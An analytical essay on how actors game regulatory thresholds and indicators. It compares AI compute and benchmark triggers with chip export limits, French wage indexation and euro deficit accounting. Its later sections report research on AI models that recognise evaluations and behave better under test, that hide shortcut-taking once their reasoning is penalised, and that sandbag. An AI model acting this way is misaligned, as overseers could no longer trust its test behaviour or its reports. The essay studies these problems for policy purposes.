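In June 2026 the US government restricted powerful models without using a published threshold. An executive order that month asked developers to give the government access to their leading models for up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts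 to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Officials who decide case by case can act within days and consider evidence that no formula anticipated, and a developer can't escape their scrutiny by keeping a number just below a threshold. But a company can't calculate in advance whether it may release a model, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats similar models alike. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The European Commission also has discretion to designate models, but the Act lists its criteria and gives providers a way to ask for a new decision.

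Some members of Congress want a more formal system. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would resemble the growth condition in Argentina's securities, and it would need an agreed measure of capability growth that regulators could defend if a company with a lot to lose challenged it.

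METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, is one candidate. Suppose a rule allowed the time horizon to double no faster than every six months. Over three months, it could grow by a factor of about 1.41. A company whose best model had a horizon of 10 hours could release one with a horizon of 14 hours three months later, but not 15. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 60 hours wide, so an evaluator could not reliably tell those two models apart. A limit measured over a year or two would be easier to enforce, because real growth would be larger compared with the error, but it would respond slowly to a sudden jump.

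A capability index would raise the data-version problem as well. Epoch AI's scores for old models can change when new results arrive. Unless the law treated the first published score as final, a company might comply with the limit on the day of release and breach it a month later without changing anything. The law would also have to handle changes to the tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1 of its index, some models' scores fell by twice as much as others'. If a growth limit had spanned that change, each company's apparent progress would have depended on how regulators joined the two versions.

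Regulators could reduce the problem by stating in advance how they will join the versions and which result has legal effect. Evaluators inside the companies would make this more practical, since they could rerun old tests on unreleased models. But rerunning the old tests would work only until they saturated, whereas INDEC could have kept calculating GDP in 1993 prices until 2035.

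## Staying below a threshold by changing what is measured

A party can avoid even a carefully written trigger without misreporting anything, because an indicator records only a few features of the thing it stands for, and changing those features may be enough. Britain's window tax, for example, used the number of windows, which assessors could count from the street, as a proxy for a householder's wealth. In the mid-eighteenth century a house with nine windows owed nothing for them, but a house with ten owed sixpence on every one, so the tenth window cost its owner five shillings a year. In *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) examined surviving tax records and found far more houses with nine windows than with ten. Owners stayed below the threshold by accepting darker rooms, while their wealth remained the same.

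As in the earlier example of bunching, how much people respond depends on how easily they can change the number. Here the number is also accurate, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it.

### The French minimum wage

France introduced a national minimum wage in 1950. A commission of employers, unions and family associations had to work out a budget for basic needs, but its members could not agree on how many bars of soap or nightshirts a worker required. In *Du SMIG au SMIC*, a history of the policy, Gautié (2020) reports that one employers' representative thought a single suit would last a lifetime, since people only wore it to weddings and funerals. The government set the wage itself. A law of July 1952 then tied it to a price index, so that the wage rose automatically once prices had risen 5% since the last adjustment, provided more than four months had passed.

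The price index covered 213 items, according to a history of the minimum wage from the Assemblée nationale. In November 1951 the upper house's economic affairs committee voted to use it but opposed automatic increases in the minimum wage, because they would take the decision away from the government (Sénat, *Bulletin des commissions*, 1951). Parliament made the increases automatic anyway, so a government that wanted to delay one had to hold down the prices of items in the index.

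There is fairly good evidence that governments have held down a price index by targeting the goods it measured. Jany-Catrice (2021), in *Derrière les chiffres de l'inflation*, writes that from the 1950s several governments froze the prices of goods in the basket, more to hold down the inflation figure than to slow inflation. The best-known episode came in 1956 and 1957, when the finance minister, Paul Ramadier, used subsidies and tax cuts on listed goods to keep the index below 149.1, the level that would trigger a rise in the minimum wage. IPP's *Salaire minimum garanti*, a table of past rates, lists the Paris minimum as 126 francs an hour in both April 1955 and April 1956. The flat rate is weak evidence on its own, because low inflation would also have left it unchanged.

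The basket was out of date as well. *Cost of Living in France* (The Press, June 1956) reported that statisticians revising it wanted to add scooters, chickens, beer and cognac. Bicycles, scooters and motorcycles had risen from 0.5% to 4% of the average person's spending. A government can keep the index down while doing less for consumers in general when the basket doesn't closely match what people buy.

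In 1957 the trigger for raising the minimum wage fell from 5% to 2%, so workers could expect smaller but more frequent increases. At the same time the government introduced a special index of 179 items for the minimum wage, alongside the general index, which by then had 250. According to CREDOC, a French institute that studies household spending, the general index represented manual and office workers in the Paris area, and the special one represented single labourers.

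A short list of prices is easier to control. Gautié reports that under the 1963 stabilisation plan, the government held down the prices of 90 of the 179 items. Suppose all prices are about to rise 3%, and a government limits the rise to 0.5% for goods that make up half of the special index. That index rises by 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75%, and the wage does not change. If the same goods make up only 30% of the general index, the general index rises by 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.25%, which would have been enough to trigger a wage increase.

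According to Gravier's Senate report, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales* (1969), the index also had to be up by more than 2% for two consecutive months to trigger an increase. A government near the limit could therefore put it off by bringing the index back below that limit every second month. The 1957 law let ministers substitute a different index by decree, too, after consulting the commission.

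The special index rose more slowly than the general one, and unions attacked it for years. At the beginning of 1966 the government replaced it with a revised general index of 259 items.

The special index cost workers less than it might seem. Measured by the general index, the purchasing power of the minimum wage was flat from 1955 to 1967. The special index rose more slowly than the general one, so governments must have granted some increases beyond the automatic ones, and Gautié confirms that they did. By 1967 the average wage had doubled in real terms since 1951, while the minimum had gained only 25%. Most of that gap would have opened even with an index that had not been manipulated, because a wage tied to prices does not share in economic growth. After the strikes of May 1968 the minimum went up by 35% at once, and the reform that Gravier was reporting on tied it partly to other wages.

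French ministers also raised low pay without raising the official minimum wage. Unions and employers tended to treat the minimum as the base for all other wages, and the government feared that an increase would push up the rest. Between 1954 and 1959 it therefore made employers pay the lowest-paid workers a separate hourly allowance on top of the minimum.

Belgium later changed the list of goods instead of their prices. Public-sector pay and benefits there go up by 2% each time the price index crosses a set threshold. Since 1994 the index used for this has left out tobacco, alcohol, petrol and diesel. Bouquin and Martinez, in *l'État et les salaires depuis 1945* (2024), say that the purpose was to delay the increases. The Belgian method was more open than the French one, but not obviously better for workers, because the French controls had at least lowered what they paid for the 90 controlled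 goods, while Belgians still paid full price for the petrol left out of the index.

French statisticians tried to protect their index by keeping the exact list of items secret, and according to Jany-Catrice they still keep it secret. A minister can't easily target goods without knowing which ones are on the list. But outsiders can't check the list either, and secrecy would be awkward in a law that companies have to obey.

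### The export limits on AI chips

The United States restricted exports of fast computers long before it wrote rules for AI chips. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so selling it to China required a licence.

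The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that missed one. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score as the A100 but a slower link. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, selling the H800 in place of the H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What Nvidia cut for China |
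|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | (original) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Link |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | (original) |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Link |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Processing |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Nothing |

The figures are for the versions used in large servers. Neither the 2022 rule nor its successor limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory.

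The link matters when thousands of chips train one model and have to keep exchanging results, so slowing it was a real loss, but engineers could work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months and published its methods. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing cores on each chip to manage communication, and arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. By the usual formula, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 was among the strongest open models of its time, which suggests that the 2022 rule had left the more valuable attribute, processing speed, alone.

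In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about the link. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800, now needed a licence. The new rule also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each scoring below 4,800, for the customer to connect.

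For chips in a lower tier, exporters had to at least notify the government before selling to China. This tier covered chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It used the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 with many of the cores switched off, so its density was 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. These figures put it just outside both parts of the lower tier. Because the rule was stricter on denser chips, the lower tier would have covered a chip with the same performance on 700 square millimetres of silicon, which would have had a density of 3.4.

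This time Nvidia cut processing and kept the fast link. It also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100. For training on a fixed body of text, where processing speed is usually the limit, the H20 is nearly seven times slower. But when a chip runs a finished model for a single user, it has to read almost the whole model from memory to write each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 3,350 / 70, or about 48 tokens a second, and the H20 about 57. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the model for all of them.

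The 2023 rule restricted an attribute that was then important for training. AI work later came to involve generating much more text, both during reinforcement learning and in the long chains of reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. This made memory bandwidth more valuable at about the time the H20 offered plenty of it.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Those were the attributes Nvidia had kept. Three months later the government said it would allow sales again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

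A January 2026 rule went further and allowed officials to consider sales of much stronger chips case by case. A chip qualifies if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X, with a score of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, qualifies narrowly. Nvidia had spent three years designing chips to stay within the government's limits, but this time the government seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips.

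Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company appeared to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

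A chip's location and ownership are also attributes that buyers can change. A Chinese company might, for example, buy through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sales to any company with a parent headquartered in China need a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, though officials disputed that there had been a gap in the rules.

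A Chinese firm barred from buying an advanced chip could also rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which means mid-February 2027. Its effect will depend a good deal on how much computing power counts as "significant", since a data centre operator might spread its Chinese customers across several sites so that no single site provides them with that much.

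### Looking for bunching in training compute

If developers respond to compute thresholds the way Nvidia responded to chip limits, there should be more models than expected just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and fewer than expected just above. The published estimates can't show whether this pattern exists.

Some well-known models fall a little short of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B comes to about 6.3 × 10^24. But companies were already making models of about this size before the European threshold existed, partly because they are convenient to run on one server. Meta also released its 70-billion-parameter model together with one that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it was probably not trying to avoid the European rules.

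A proper test would compare the number of models on each side of the threshold, as Oates and Schwab did for houses, using exact window counts for hundreds of them. This is harder for AI models because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and Epoch AI treats even its most confident estimates as accurate only to within about a factor of three.

A rough calculation suggests that errors in compute estimates could hide bunching just below a threshold. Suppose researchers know of 30 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that the same spacing continues below 10^25. If every developer planning to use between 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP cuts compute to just under 10^25, about five models move below the threshold. With errors of up to a factor of three, estimates for those five could fall anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, a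 range that would contain nearly 30 models without any cuts. Most of the five would have appeared in that range anyway, so the estimates would look much the same whether or not developers had made the cuts.

Exact figures from developers would help, but the Commission accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30%, and a developer close to the threshold may prefer to publish nothing. The developers who report to the Commission are mainly those who have crossed the threshold or expect to, while evidence of bunching would come from those just below it. The Commission could learn more by asking for figures from every developer above, say, half the threshold.

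There is even less data at 10^26, because far fewer models have come close to it. The rules that use this threshold have also changed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and California's law took effect a year later. Compute can also fall for reasons unrelated to these rules. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and suggested that OpenAI had found it could gain more by spending on later stages of training.

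The largest developers seem unlikely to bunch strongly just below the threshold. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut it by four-fifths to avoid the European duties, and its competitors would not cut theirs. A smaller company planning 1.2 × 10^25 has much more reason to stop early.

### Whether designing to the limit is compliance

Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. On this view, a company that sells a chip below a published threshold has complied with the law. If the government had wanted to stop the sale of every useful AI chip, it could have written the rule to do so. This is a strong argument, because companies can't plan around a regulator's unstated wishes, and regulators sometimes want companies to design to the limit, as with limits on pollution.

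Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, took the opposite view in December 2023. She warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still let China do AI, the department would control it the next day. But the H20 remained on sale until April 2025. If a government acts on such a warning, the published limit becomes less useful to everyone, including companies that aren't trying to get around it.

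Each side is right in some cases, depending largely on the choice of attribute. Cutting the A800's link did little to stop a customer from training a good model, so the rule could fail even if Nvidia complied. The rule partly succeeded with the H20, because cutting its processing made it a much worse chip for training. Before publishing a limit, a regulator could ask engineers which attribute they would give up first and what the product could still do without it.

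A rule that applies when a product exceeds any one of several limits is harder to avoid than one that applies only when it exceeds all of them, but it also covers more products that nobody was worried about. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

By that test, training compute is a better attribute than link speed, and bunching below 10^25 would partly achieve the law's aim. But besides using distillation, a developer can make up for a smaller training run by having the finished model compute for longer on each question, since those operations count as use, not training.

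Case-by-case licensing gives chip designers no fixed threshold to stay below, but the officials who decide can come under pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed export-control staff to approve H200 sales faster.

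## Raising a score without raising what it stands for

Nvidia's chips for China really were slower in the respects that the export rules measured. An indicator can also improve while the thing it stands for stays much the same. Several European governments reduced their reported budget deficits this way in the late 1990s, in time to join the euro.

### The 3% deficit test

To join the euro, a country needed sustainable public finances, and the main test under the Maastricht Treaty was whether its annual government deficit exceeded 3% of GDP. According to the Bundesbank's *Opinion of the Central Bank Council concerning convergence in the European Union* (1998), a country could still pass with a deficit above 3% if the deficit had fallen substantially and continuously to a level close to that figure, or if the excess was exceptional and temporary. Still, governments aimed for 3.0% or less in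 1997, because that year's figures would decide which countries joined first.

Most forecasters expected France to miss the target. The Independent reported that France Télécom, the state-owned telephone company, would pay the government 37.5 billion francs, or 0.5% of GDP, before its privatisation. In return, the state took over the company's pension liabilities. The payment counted as revenue in 1997, while the pensions would add to government spending for decades. If the payment equalled the expected cost of the pensions, it made the government no richer.

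Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had accepted this treatment by mid-November 1996, when a British MP asked about it in Parliament (Hansard, 1996). It had first consulted a committee of national statistical offices and central banks, many of whose members objected. France reported a 1997 deficit of exactly 3.0%. The Council of the European Union (1998) noted that this equalled the reference value and lifted its finding that the French deficit was excessive.

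Italy had further to go, with a 1996 deficit of 7.1% of GDP. In 1997 it levied a one-off "Eurotax" worth 0.6% of GDP and promised to refund part of it later. In March it added a deficit-cutting package of 15.5 trillion lire. Gumbel (1997), in *Italy unveils its prescription for EMU status*, thought the package looked more like accounting tricks than real cuts. Italy reported a deficit of 2.7% for the year.

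*Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (Koen and van den Noord, 2004) lists the one-off measures and creative accounting that were publicly known and worth at least 0.1% of GDP. The last column below adds these back to the deficits governments first reported.

| Country | 1996 deficit (% of GDP) | 1997 deficit | Listed measures, 1997 | 1997 deficit without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
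| Spain | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Portugal | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| France | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Italy | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Without the listed measures, only France and Italy of these five would have been above 3%, and France could have argued that 3.5% was close enough. Most of Italy's improvement came from other sources. The measures were worth 0.4% of GDP in 1996, so without them the deficit fell from 7.5% to 4.1%, about three-quarters of the reported fall, partly because interest rates on Italy's debt were lower. France and Italy at least used these measures publicly, whereas Greece's reported deficits later turned out to be wrong.

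The Bundesbank had warned that meeting the tests only at entry was not enough, particularly if the measures would reverse later. Government balance sheets give some idea of how much of the adjustment lasted. If a government sells a building for €10 billion and uses the money to repay debt, its debt and assets both fall by €10 billion and its net worth is unchanged. Milesi-Ferretti and Moriyama (2004), in *Fiscal Adjustment in EU Countries*, found that between 1992 and 1997 changes in EU governments' debts closely followed changes in their assets and were only weakly related to changes in net worth. Countries that started with more debt ran down their financial assets more. Net worth fell in every country they studied except Sweden, though partly because of weak economies.

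Other economists have looked for concealment in the gap between a government's deficit and the rise in its debt. If the deficit is 3 and debt rises by 5, the gap is 2, perhaps because the government put 2 into a state company and recorded this as buying an asset. *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2004) found that larger gaps went with smaller reported deficits once the EU's rules applied. The pattern was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when real cuts hurt most.

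Alves, Mendes and Silva Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, argue that many studies in this line of research calculate the gap wrongly. If the deficit is 5, of which 3 is interest, and debt also rises by 5, the true gap is zero. Subtracting only the deficit before interest gives a gap of 3, and this false gap will tend to move with the deficit. In data for 27 countries from 1995 to 2024, calculating the gap correctly reduces its correlation with the budget balance from −0.77 to −0.13. Von Hagen and Wolff's formula already subtracts the whole deficit, so the criticism applies more to later work than to theirs. But a correlation of −0.13 is not much evidence of large-scale concealment.

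It is also unclear how far the 3% line itself was responsible. Between 1993 and 2003, governments used at least one of the measures listed by Koen and van den Noord in 60% of cases where the deficit without them was above 3%, and in 32% of cases where it was below. Part of that difference comes from the calculation, because removing the effect of a measure makes the deficit larger. The share was also lower just above 3% than just below it, at 31% for deficits between 3% and 4% and 55% for those between 2% and 3%. Governments with very large deficits used such measures more often, but a general wish to make bad accounts look better would explain that at least as well as a response to the threshold.

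### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score can rise in a similar way if a model was trained on the questions. Developers train models on text from the web, where benchmark questions appear in public datasets, research papers and forums. The training data can also contain reworded or translated questions, or synthetic text written by another model that was trained on them. Even a private test can leak, because anyone who runs it on a developer's servers sends the developer the questions.

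Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can solve 60% of them without having memorised any answers. If it has memorised the answers to 100, it will get those right and solve 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%.

The simplest check for this kind of contamination is to search the training data for long strings of words from the test. Developers can then compare scores on the questions that appeared in the data with scores on the rest. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training set. Meta's report on Llama 2 identified similar problems.

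A search for overlapping text misses reworded test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on such questions. The model matched GPT-4's scores on the benchmarks, and the usual searches found no overlap.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can sometimes test the model for contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does this using the order of a benchmark's questions. A model that has never seen the benchmark is no more likely to favor the published order than any other, so it would assign that order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles only 1 time in 100. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it fails if the developer shuffled the questions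 before training.

Writing new questions of the same kind is a more direct test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that could more easily reproduce the old questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time had probably seen some of the old questions too, but they could also do the arithmetic and lost very little.

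### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, seemed to avoid contamination by having no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

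Choosing the best of 27 scores also selects for luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If all 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. To test the role of luck, the study submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

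Companies whose models appeared more often also collected more data on what visitors ask and prefer. By the study's estimate, OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received about 30%. To test how much such data helped, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share of Arena data increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve.

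The organisers replied that any provider could ask for private testing, that their policy had been public for a year, and that testing helps companies release the version people like best. They objected to a simulation in the paper that treated all versions as equally good, when the top-scoring one may have won because it was better. They also pointed out that the jump in the win rate was measured by an automated judge rather than by human votes.

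Those are fair points, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. New votes after a release should also correct much of the effect of luck. But the result from the two identical copies does not depend on the simulation, and luck was not the only problem. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard, but the rating came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked about 32nd when the site tested it. The organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

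### Tests that measure something else

A score can be free of contamination and luck and still mislead if the test does not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on AI and language processing. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, about half used a disputed definition, for example of "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a test with 100 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a rival's score of 84% may be higher only by chance.

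About a quarter of the benchmarks used whatever material was convenient, such as existing exams. One example in the review is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score on them does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

The review judged benchmarks by what their papers reported, and a test can be valid even if nobody has published an argument for its validity. The sample was also academic, so it is weaker evidence about the tests companies use to decide on safeguards. But similar faults turn up in safety tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers already knew about, and 79% give a pass or fail rate as their only or main result.

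A failure rate is of little use for judging risk unless one also knows how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a sample of real queries, and sexual ones 5.93%. By that formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's table gives about one in 830 for sexual requests, which does not follow from its figures.) The formula ignores how serious each harm is, so it does not measure risk either.

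Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software, can go wrong in more ways than tests that only ask questions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the right response to those requests was to leave the booking alone. Caban argues that such flaws multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, then 42% is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true percentages and the flaws may overlap.

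The gaps in coverage are perhaps more serious for regulators. Caban also reports an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities named under the EU AI Act. More than 60% of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to make things up. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help. A developer could therefore raise its scores on all of these benchmarks without producing any evidence about those three abilities.

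### Models that recognise a test

So far the comparison with economic statistics has held up reasonably well. A government that brings revenue forward and a company that publishes its best result are both choosing what to show. But an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which nothing in a price index or a deficit figure can do.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest parallel to an AI model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers had to design that, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its training data includes many benchmarks and discussions of AI safety testing, and test scenarios often look artificial.

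In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher likelihood 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for the human comparison group, and guessing would give 50%.

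Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evidence that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test (Schoen and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited its reasoning to remove that idea, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model's belief that it was in a test, and may not carry over to ordinary use.

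Developers now report the problem in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. By February 2026 the problem had interfered with an outside evaluation. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw no glaring misalignment in early versions of the model, but those versions mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about their alignment without substantial further work. That seems more worrying than any such percentage, because the evaluators could not tell how much good behaviour in their tests revealed about the model's alignment.

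Counts like these include only what a model writes down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's October 2026 account of safety work on one of its models, describes how this kind of evidence can fail. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. By Google's count, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could have passed for better behaviour, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a deliberate experiment at OpenAI, in which a model penalised for openly planning to cheat on programming tasks learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise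 what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong pressure on that reasoning.

This is a direct case of Goodhart's law. The written reasoning was useful evidence because nobody was rewarding or punishing it, and the penalty changed that. Similarly, a developer could train a model to stop mentioning tests and then report a lower rate of test recognition in its next system card, even though the model still recognised tests as often as before.

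A capability threshold can reward a low score, whereas most people who distort a benchmark want a high one. If a score above a certain level brings extra duties or delays a release, the developer gains by staying under it, and so might a model that acts to stay in use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that developers can make models underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. A low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score on a clean test is of ability, so a regulator needs some evidence that the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance and that the model gave it.

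### Whether the decay is inevitable

Gasser and colleagues conclude that every measure of AI inevitably becomes less informative once developers optimise for it hard enough. They think this happens faster in AI because benchmark results can feed back into training without a person having to work out how to cheat.

The claim is hard to test as stated, because whenever a measure still works, one can say that nobody has pushed it hard enough. The European figures suggest that a measure can recover after it decays. Milesi-Ferretti and Moriyama found that between 1998 and 2002, after the first countries had qualified for the euro, changes in debt again moved closely with changes in net worth. The 3% limit was still in force, but countries no longer risked exclusion, and faster growth made the limit easier to meet. One-off measures became common again when growth slowed after 2001. Debt figures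 seem to have been less informative only while governments were desperate.

The evidence suggests that scores are likely to rise without the ability they stand for unless someone prevents it, but that this isn't inevitable. On the arithmetic problems, the leading models did nearly as well on new questions as on old ones that had been public for years, so their scores still reflected their ability, even though such a benchmark eventually saturates. Results also feed straight back into training only if a developer lets them. A test puts much less pressure on the model if an outside evaluator keeps the questions and scores until after release, although a model that has learned to recognise tests in general may recognise that one too.

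Gasser and colleagues recommend several separate measures instead of a single combined score. Koen and van den Noord similarly proposed that the EU watch gross debt and the government's cash balance alongside the deficit. This would catch a government that hid spending by recording it as an investment, because its cash balance would still fall and its debt would still rise. It would have missed the 1997 operations, because France Télécom and Italian taxpayers paid their governments real money, which made the deficit, the cash balance and the debt all look better. Only a measure that included future pensions and refunds would have shown the cost.

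Extra measures therefore help only if a trick that raises one leaves another unchanged or lowers it. Ten public benchmarks taken from the web may all be contaminated. A public benchmark, a set of new questions and records of how the model performs in real work are less likely to fail together. The records are currently the weakest of the three. A March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the essay cites, found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

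A legal trigger also has to combine the measures. As with the chip limits, a rule that any one measure can trigger will cover cases that nobody was worried about. If each of ten independent tests had a 5% chance of triggering the duty by mistake, the rule would cover about 40% of harmless models.

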